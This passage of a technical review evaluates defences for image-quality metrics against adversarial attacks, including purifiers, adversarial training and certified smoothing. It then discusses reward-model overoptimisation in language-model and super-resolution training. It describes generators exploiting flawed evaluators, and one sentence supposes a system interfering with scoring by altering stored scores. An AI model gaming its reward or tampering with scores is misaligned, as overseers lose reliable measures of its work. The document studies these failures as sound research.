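The error was 88% under an adaptive attack on the mirrored metric and 60% under an ordinary attack on the undefended one. These figures should be about the same, so the adaptive tests probably used a harsher mix of attacks or different images. Mirroring is therefore a fairer baseline for the adaptive results than the undefended metric. Against that baseline, resizing removes almost none of the error, while differentiable JPEG removes nearly two thirds.

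Differentiable JPEG also compares well with DiffPure. It keeps far more clean accuracy, preserves the ranking better under adaptive attack and runs about 100 times faster. DiffPure's score error is five points lower, but that gap is small compared with the 15 to 19 points of variation between metrics and attacks for these two purifiers. Gushchin and colleagues judged DISCO and DiffPure the best when they measured error from the purified clean image instead and took unaware and adaptive attacks together. That measure excludes DiffPure's large effect on clean scores.

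Ordinary JPEG has no adaptive result because its rounding blocks the gradient, but that doesn't make it any safer.

Gushchin and colleagues suggest that the most effective purifiers work best because their randomness makes it harder for an attacker to adapt to them. This explanation fits rotation, cropping and DiffPure, but not JPEG compression or Real-ESRGAN, which normally give the same output for the same input. An attacker can also average over random draws, so if these attacks used only one draw per step, the results for the random purifiers are too favourable.

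### What a lone cheat could gain

The correlations under attack were measured with every image attacked, so they can stay high when all the scores rise together. In a real ranking, most people submit unaltered images and a few cheat, so the relevant measure is how far a cheater can raise their own image's score.

Differentiable JPEG has the best correlation under adaptive attack, 0.65, but its average error is 32% of the metric's range. On a 100-point scale, an error that large could lift a mediocre photograph past most of its competitors. Rotation has the lowest average error, at 19%. Part of each error comes from the purifier's own effect on the score, so the attacker's real gain may be smaller. But if the tolerated shift τ is a few points, none of these purifiers keeps the average error close to it under adaptive attack.

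Many real attackers would fall between the two cases in the table. They might guess that a website compresses or denoises images before scoring them, but not know which method it uses. Gushchin and colleagues did not test whether an attack built for one purifier also works against another, and they list this as one of the gaps in their work.

### Why the averages vary so much

The undefended error of 60% has a reported spread of plus or minus 57 points. Much of this spread comes from the choice of metrics. The researchers used their group's earlier benchmark of 15 undefended metrics, *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics* (2023), to pick seven that differ widely in robustness. Two of the seven, MANIQA and Meta-IQA, were among the five most resistant in that test. An average over resistant and fragile metrics describes neither kind well. Switching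 to a more robust metric may help as much as adding a purifier.

Comparing two purifiers on the same metric and the same attack would be more informative than comparing these averages, because it would remove the variation between metrics. The leading purifiers did, however, rank in the same order at all three attack strengths.

The way the researchers chose settings also favours purifiers with an adjustable strength, such as JPEG or rotation. They tried five settings for each of these and reported the one with the highest correlation under unaware attack, while DISCO, MPRNet and Real-ESRGAN had only one setting each. The setting that works best against an unaware attacker may not be the best against an adaptive one.

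Some errors exceed 100% of the metric's range, possibly because of how MSU defined that range. In its other benchmark, the group uses the difference between the highest and lowest scores on one collection of images. If it did the same here, an attack could push a score well outside that range.

The benchmark also measured how closely purified images resembled the originals, by adding SSIM to a scaled version of PSNR. Attacked images averaged 1.93 before purification, and the best purifier's output averaged 1.77, so every purifier took the images further from the originals than the attack had. (Mirroring and rotation do much worse, but only because the measure compares pixels position by position.) A purifier can make a quality metric's score steadier, but it does so by adding changes of its own, which may also affect the score.

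### Adversarial training has no comparable result

Gushchin and colleagues trained each metric in six ways, combining two rules for lowering the labels with three radii, and the SSIM rule with the smallest radius did best. But they used only two metrics, both fragile, while the purifier averages cover seven, including some that resist attack without a defence. Fragile metrics have more to gain from a defence, so the two sets of averages can't be compared.

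*Increasing the Robustness of Image Quality Assessment Models Through Adversarial Training* (2024), the relabelling study described earlier, comes closest to a direct comparison. It compared adversarial training with resizing at equal clean accuracy, and adversarial training did better once the attacker adapted. But the benchmark shows that resizing is one of the weakest purifiers against an adaptive attacker, so it was easy to beat. Differentiable JPEG would be much harder to beat, and it loses so little clean accuracy that it could be compared with adversarial training on nearly equal terms.

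### Certified methods on ten images

Four of the six certified methods were designed for classifiers, so Gushchin and colleagues first turned the score into a class by dividing each metric's range into ten equal segments and adding one class above the range and one below. Each of these methods classifies noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class, or abstains if the counts are too close. It also certifies a radius within which the class can't change. The other two methods return the median score and a limit on how far it can move.

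| Method | Score error under attack | Correlation, clean → attacked | Abstentions | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 2.5% | 0.63 → 0.59 | 5% | radius 0.19 |
| Voting, with a denoiser | 11.3% | 0.78 → 0.59 | 6% | radius 0.20 |
| Voting, with one-step diffusion | 1.2% | 0.78 → 0.76 | 10% | radius 0.19 |
| Voting, with multi-step diffusion (DensePure) | 1.0% | 0.78 → 0.76 | 7% | radius 0.18 |
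| Median | 10.2% | 0.67 → 0.64 | none | shift within 1.3% |
| Median, with a denoiser | 12.6% | 0.79 → 0.75 | none | shift within 1.3% |

Gushchin and colleagues conclude that certified methods generally beat purifiers on both score error and correlation. A reader might be wary of that conclusion because the errors leave out the defence's effect on clean scores, and the results don't separate unaware attackers from adaptive ones. Even so, the two median methods have errors of 10% to 13%, about the same as mirroring and JPEG against unaware attackers.

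The correlations are very uncertain. For a single metric, a correlation of 0.75 on ten images is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.94. Averaging over seven metrics helps only partly, because they all score the same ten images. Four of the six methods appear to agree with people better than the undefended metrics did on 1,000 images, which would be surprising because the defended metrics have to score noisy copies. Shumitskaya and colleagues used much larger samples and found that median smoothing with a denoiser lost some accuracy on all three of their image collections.

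The low errors of three of the voting methods need to be read with care because they are measured in classes, each ten points wide on a 100-point scale. If an attack adds three points, an image that moves from 52 to 55 stays in its class and shows no error, while one that moves from 58 to 61 changes class and shows an error of ten points. Over many images with evenly spread scores, three in ten change class, so the average error is the correct three points. With only ten images, the result depends heavily on how close their scores happen to be to a class boundary.

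However, abstentions can bias the error downwards, because votes are closest near a boundary. Suppose a method abstains whenever the score is within half a point of a boundary, which would happen for about 10% of images. If an attack adds one point to every score, an image at 59.2 moves to 60.2, where the method abstains, and an image at 59.7 already had no class. No image moves from one class to another, so if the average leaves out abstentions, the measured error is zero even though every score has risen. The two lowest errors in the table are also close to zero. Using classes isn't enough to guarantee a low error, though, since voting with an ordinary denoiser had an error of 11.3%.

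Classes also make the score less useful, because a website can't use it to rank two photographs in the same class. The guarantee is uneven too. An image in the middle of a class may have a large certified radius, while one near a boundary has almost none.

The median methods keep the full score, and their results show most clearly how little the certificates cover. The certificate limits the shift to 1.3% of the range, but the attacks moved the median by an average of 10.2%, nearly eight times as much. The proof still holds because it covers only changes up to a certain radius, and the attacks that moved the median past the limit must have exceeded that radius.

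Gushchin and colleagues add that guarantees obtained on one dataset don't transfer to unseen data. That is true of the average certified radius, which may be smaller on other images, but a defender can still compute a valid certificate for any new image.

### How much of an image a certified radius covers

The preprint doesn't state the brightness scale for its certified radii. It defines images on a scale from 0 to 255 but writes its training radii as fractions of 255, and work on smoothing usually scales brightness from 0 to 1. The calculations below assume 0 to 1, which is the generous reading because on a scale from 0 to 255 the certificates would cover changes 255 times smaller.

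As before, an equal change to every value of a 512 × 384 colour image has an L2 norm 768 times its size. Changing every value by 2/255, the smallest radius in the adversarial training, therefore gives an L2 norm of

$$768\times\frac{2}{255}\approx 6.0,$$

which is about 30 times the certified radius of 0.18 to 0.20. A certificate of 0.19 covers a change to the whole image of only about a sixteenth of one brightness level at every value. Images stored in the usual way, with 256 whole levels, can't even represent a change that small.

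The certificate allows larger changes to each value if they are confined to a small area. An attacker could change every value in a 14 × 14 pixel square, about a thousandth of the image, by two levels and stay within the radius. Turning a single black pixel white has an L2 norm of √3, or about 1.7, which is nine times the radius. One of the benchmark's black-box attacks works by changing a few pixels, so the certificates may not cover even that attack.

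More noise would give a larger radius, but reaching 6.0 would take too much. With 2,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, median smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 2.7σ, as explained earlier, so a radius of 6.0 would require noise with a standard deviation of at least 2.2, more than twice the distance from black to white. That much noise would make fine detail and compression artefacts impossible to see.

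The larger radius in adversarial training comes with no guarantee, so it doesn't make adversarial training the stronger defence. The two numbers can't be used to tell which method would better withstand a given attack.

### Compute for a million images

The next table converts running times into GPU-hours per million images. The purifier times come from the benchmark, which ran on Nvidia A100 GPUs, and exclude the time needed to run the metric itself. The times for the smoothed metrics come from *FS-IQA* and include it. The hardware may differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful.

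| Defence | Time per image | GPU-hours per million images |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | 0.00001 s | under 0.01 |
| Real-ESRGAN | 0.006 s | 1.6 |
| Differentiable JPEG | 0.027 s | 7.6 |
| DISCO | 0.072 s | 20 |
| MPRNet | 0.089 s | 25 |
| DiffPure | 2.6 s | 730 |
| Median smoothing, with certificate | 4.2 s | 1,170 |
| DMS-IQA, with certificate | 7.9 s | 2,190 |

DiffPure would take eight GPUs almost four days, but that estimate depends a lot on the set-up. In the group's earlier purifier study, DiffPure cleaned 3.1 images per second, and at that rate a million images would take only about 90 GPU-hours. That study used different images and may have used a different number of diffusion steps.

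The benchmark gives no times for its certified methods, but the slowest, DensePure, must take far longer than DiffPure because it runs a multi-step diffusion model on every noisy copy of an image. If each run took as long as DiffPure's and DensePure used 100 copies per image, a million images would need about 73,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 5,000 for the entire benchmark.

Adversarial training is done once, while DiffPure has to run on every image. At the benchmark's speed, DiffPure would take about as long to process 6,300 images as LinearityIQA took to train in the relabelling study, which was 275 minutes.

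## Do the defences hold when a system is optimised against the score?

Every attack in the benchmark started from a particular photograph and changed it only slightly. A generator or language model trained to score highly can produce any output, and training moves it towards outputs that the evaluator overrates. The limit ρ(x′, x) ≤ r no longer applies, because there is no original input x to stay close to.

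A certificate covers only inputs within r of the one it was computed for, so it gives almost no information about an output far away. Shumitskaya and colleagues, using their stronger setting, certified that a change of up to 0.36 in L2 norm would raise the score by at most 2.1% of the metric's range on average. If training changes every pixel value in a generator's 512 × 384 output by ten brightness levels, the total change has an L2 norm of about 30, which is 84 steps of 0.36. Even if every image along the way had an equally tight certificate, the permitted increases would add up to about 175% of the range, so the score could rise from the bottom of the scale to the top.

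A system that can act on its surroundings may also interfere with the scoring process, for instance by changing the stored scores. Defences applied to the input do not protect against this.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Choosing the output with the highest score can favour overrated outputs, even if nobody trains or attacks anything. Suppose a language model writes 100 equally good responses, and the reward model's errors are independent and normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of three points. The largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, so the highest-scoring response is overrated by about 7.5 points on average.

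Responses usually differ in quality, so choosing the highest score also does some good. Suppose true quality varies normally too, with a standard deviation of four points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5, and the winning score averages 12.5 points above the mean. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

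$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality}+\text{variance of error}}=\frac{16}{25}.$$

The winner is therefore about 8.0 points better than average, and the other 4.5 points are error. A perfect evaluator would have found a response about 10.0 points better than average.

Drawing more candidates improves the chosen response but also exaggerates its score more. With 1,000 responses, the winning score averages 16.2 points above the mean, of which 10.4 are real improvement and 5.8 are error.

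### Ranking with certified intervals

Certified intervals can show when the choice of a winner depends on very small differences. If an attacker may change either candidate by up to r, A is certain to outrank B only if A's lower bound is above B's upper bound.

Suppose three photographs score 64, 61 and 55, each with a certified interval four points wide, close to the average for DMS-IQA on KonIQ at r = 0.36. The intervals are 62 to 66, 59 to 63, and 53 to 57. The first two overlap between 62 and 63, so the certificates can't rule out that a small change would reverse their order. Both are certain to outrank the third. A cautious system would treat the first two as tied and let a person or a second evaluator choose between them. Among the 100 responses in the earlier example, intervals of this width would typically leave four or five candidates tied.

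Comparing many candidates also requires higher confidence in each bound. A hundred candidates with two bounds each have 200 bounds in total. If each bound has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 20%.

The intervals don't remove the selection effect, because a photograph that the evaluator overrates can still have a narrow interval well above everyone else's.

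### When true quality starts to fall

In the example with normally distributed errors, true quality keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. But Gao and colleagues found that it eventually falls when people optimise against actual reward models.

Asking people to judge enough responses would have cost too much, so the researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of responses labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

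They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. For best-of-n selection it has a simple formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 3.6 for 100 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

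Here α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates. At 60,000 candidates it has fallen to 1.16, so the decline is slow at first. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

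Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence than best-of-n selection for a similar gain, so the two methods can't share one safe KL limit.

Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer responses higher may keep doing so long after extra length stops improving them. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

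The gold model is itself a learned evaluator. The experiment measures how far the small reward models depart from it, so it cannot detect mistakes they share with the gold model or mistakes people make when they judge responses.

### How much does more data help?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and focused on the amount of training data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their reward models had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts.

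The highest gold score that selection reached grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6. The exact curve is uncertain because ln M fitted about as well for the smallest reward model, but M and √M fitted much worse.

Their theory gives a similar limit. If the quality of responses is independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the average gain is at most

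$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, further optimisation can't raise the limit. For best-of-n selection, K is about ln n − 1, so the number of candidates worth drawing grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about any response outside the pair. Real reward models do generalise, and those in this experiment had to, because none of the test prompts appeared in training. The theory also explains a plateau in true quality better than a fall, because its ideal reward model gives every unfamiliar response an average score, so optimising harder never lowers true quality on average. A real reward model can give an unfamiliar response a very high score, and a language model in training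 may find that response. Aouad and colleagues only selected among responses from a fixed model, and they leave tests with policy training and human preferences to later work.

Optimising too long also produces much milder failures than searching for the reward model's worst mistakes. Bukharin and colleagues trained a language model for 150 steps in a synthetic test where quality peaked at step 50. They counted how often it wrote a response that the reward model scored above average but the gold model placed at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. It did so on 1.3% of test prompts, while their adversarial policy, trained to find such responses, did so on all of them. The over-optimised model often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting.

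### Image-quality metrics as training losses

Engineers can optimise an image generator against a quality metric in the same way. Most of the evidence comes from super-resolution, which enlarges a small image by inventing the missing detail. Many different enlargements are consistent with the same small image, so the generator has many ways to exploit the metric.

Kashkarov, Chistov and colleagues (2024), in *Can No-Reference Quality-Assessment Methods Serve as Perceptual Losses for Super-Resolution?*, trained three video super-resolution models on pixel error, then continued training with one of seven no-reference metrics added to the loss. For most of the metrics, this raised the metric's own score, by as much as 83% for HyperIQA, while scores on the full-reference metrics LPIPS and PieAPP worsened by up to 111%. Training with several of the metrics produced coloured dots, and MANIQA also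 produced green dotted edges and shapes like eyes. The older measures PSNR and SSIM hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those could miss the damage.

Adding LPIPS to the loss reduced most of these patterns, though those from NIMA remained. LPIPS compares the output with the original, so the generator can't move as freely towards whatever the no-reference metric scores too highly. The researchers judged, without human ratings, that the artefacts cancelled out the gain in scores.

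CLIP-IQA produced no such patterns in that study, but it failed in *FinPercep-RM* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which used it as the reward for three image super-resolution models. On all four test collections, every model's CLIP-IQA score rose while its MUSIQ, MANIQA and LIQE scores fell. LPIPS also worsened wherever the researchers reported it. They describe local artefacts and an unrealistic, painted look. The next table shows one model, DiT4SR, on the RealSR collection. The last column uses FinPercep-RM, the researchers' own reward model, designed to find local defects.

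| Metric | Before | CLIP-IQA as reward | FinPercep-RM as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| MUSIQ | 68.1 | 66.8 | 70.9 |
| MANIQA | 0.661 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| LIQE | 3.98 | 3.86 | 4.29 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |

A metric can still be useful as a loss if engineers restrict the generator. In *Augmenting Perceptual Super-Resolution via Image Quality Predictors*, Zhang, Rangrej and colleagues (2025) found that optimising a super-resolution network directly on MUSIQ produced regular artefacts like those of an adversarial attack. The artefacts disappeared when the team used LoRA, which freezes the network's weights and trains only a small set of added ones. For one network, SwinIR, the average MUSIQ score rose from 66.4 to 69.7, and three other no-reference metrics improved too. In a user study, people preferred the version that combined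 this training with MUSIQ-based selection of training images over one that relied on human selection.

Some of the gain in MUSIQ may still be false. One version of another network, Real-ESRGAN, averaged 72.7 on MUSIQ, while the best of the five high-resolution versions available for each test image averaged 69.6. An enlargement of a degraded copy is unlikely to look better than all five. The Q-Align score, which wasn't part of the loss, also improved but stayed below its value for the best high-resolution versions.

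MUSIQ also often scores over-enhanced images too highly, a weakness that a generator could exploit by learning to produce them. Its rankings matched people's on 83% of ordinary pairs of enlarged images. Zhang and colleagues then tested it on 1,270 sets of images in which people had judged at least one artificially enhanced version to be worse than the original. In 95% of these sets, MUSIQ ranked a worse version above one that people considered about as good as the original. A metric's accuracy on ordinary pairs can therefore be a poor guide to how it will score over-enhanced images.

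### A smoothed metric as a denoising loss

Shumitskaya and colleagues tested whether smoothing a metric makes it a better loss. They added noise to 100 images, then adjusted each image over 1,000 steps to improve its score from the DBCNN metric. The loss also included pixel error, with a small weight. They then measured the remaining pixel error as root mean squared error (RMSE).

| Metric in the loss | Final RMSE |
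|---|---|
| Undefended DBCNN | 0.173 |
| Median smoothing alone | 0.176 |
| With a denoiser trained on pixels | 0.170 |
| DMS-IQA | 0.159 |

DMS-IQA left 8% less error than the undefended metric, but smoothing without the denoiser was slightly worse than no defence, so the denoiser seems to matter more than the smoothing. The denoiser was trained to remove Gaussian noise, the same kind used in the test, so the benefit may not carry over to blur or missing detail.

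This is weak evidence about training a generator, because the researchers adjusted images one at a time, used a very small step size to limit the changes, and reported no human ratings. Part of their description is also probably wrong, because they give a starting RMSE of 0.2 for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which should produce an RMSE of about 0.1.

The certificate can't explain the improvement either. Reducing the RMSE of a 512 × 384 image from 0.2 to 0.159 moves the image an L2 distance of at least 31, but the largest radius in the main experiments was 0.36.

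### Purifying outputs during training

If engineers put a purifier P in the training loop, the generator's reward for an output x becomes f(P(x)), where f is the evaluator. Training optimises against the purifier and evaluator together, much as an adaptive attacker would. Blocking the gradient gives little protection, because reinforcement learning can work from the scores alone. If the purifier is random, training over many outputs averages out the randomness.

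Purification also stops the score from penalising some faults. If the purifier P removes grain, a grainy image and a clean one may receive the same score, but the user sees the image from before purification. Similarly, if a reward model scores only paraphrases of a language model's outputs, clumsy writing in the originals doesn't lower the reward. Over a long training run, the outputs could accumulate the faults that the purifier hides. Showing users the purified output would avoid this, but the purifier would then be part of the generator and no longer a defence.

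### Retraining the evaluator as the generator changes

Adversarial training suits this problem better, because engineers can repeat it on the generator's new outputs. The reward-model results described earlier are mixed. Bukharin and colleagues delayed the decline by repeating the search after each retraining. Baldo and colleagues retrained once on known exploits and mostly got new exploits.

Gao and colleagues calculated how much regular renewal might help. Suppose engineers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model on fresh human judgements for each. If every new reward model is as reliable near the current language model as the first was near the original, and the distances add up, renewal increases the final gain by

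$$\beta d\ln k.$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the net gain from a single reward model has fallen to zero by d = 7.4. With four stages, the gain at the same distance is about 5.1. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short. Renewal also does not reduce the ordinary selection effect, which adds to the error at every stage.

*FinPercep-RM* applies a related idea to its reward model. It built 30,000 training images by swapping regions between real photographs and the output of super-resolution models, then trained the reward model to predict a map of the defects and use it in the overall score. It introduced the reward model in stages, starting with plain CLIP-IQA and moving to larger versions as the generator improved. On one collection, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score rose from 71.8 before this training to 73.5 with the stages and 72.0 without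 them.

The 30,000 images stay the same throughout what the researchers call co-evolution. The reward model therefore learns more about the faults of existing super-resolution models but gets no examples of new faults that the generator develops in response. Adding the generator's latest outputs, with human ratings, at each stage would test whether the reward model can learn to detect these new faults as they appear.

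### What smoothing leaves behind

Smoothing can remove errors that change sharply between neighbouring inputs, which also helps when the score is used to select responses. Suppose the three-point error in the earlier example has two independent parts. One varies sharply, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and the other is constant across the neighbourhood, with a standard deviation of 1.8. If smoothing removes the first part and does no harm, the highest-scoring of 100 responses is on average 9.1 points better than the mean, up from 8.0, and its score is on average 1.9 points too high, down from 4.5.

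A generator in training can still exploit the broad errors, and it isn't limited to 100 draws from a fixed distribution. If a metric overrates sharpened photographs, noisy copies of an over-sharpened photograph are all still over-sharpened, so their median score is also too high. Training the generator to raise that median will keep increasing the sharpness.
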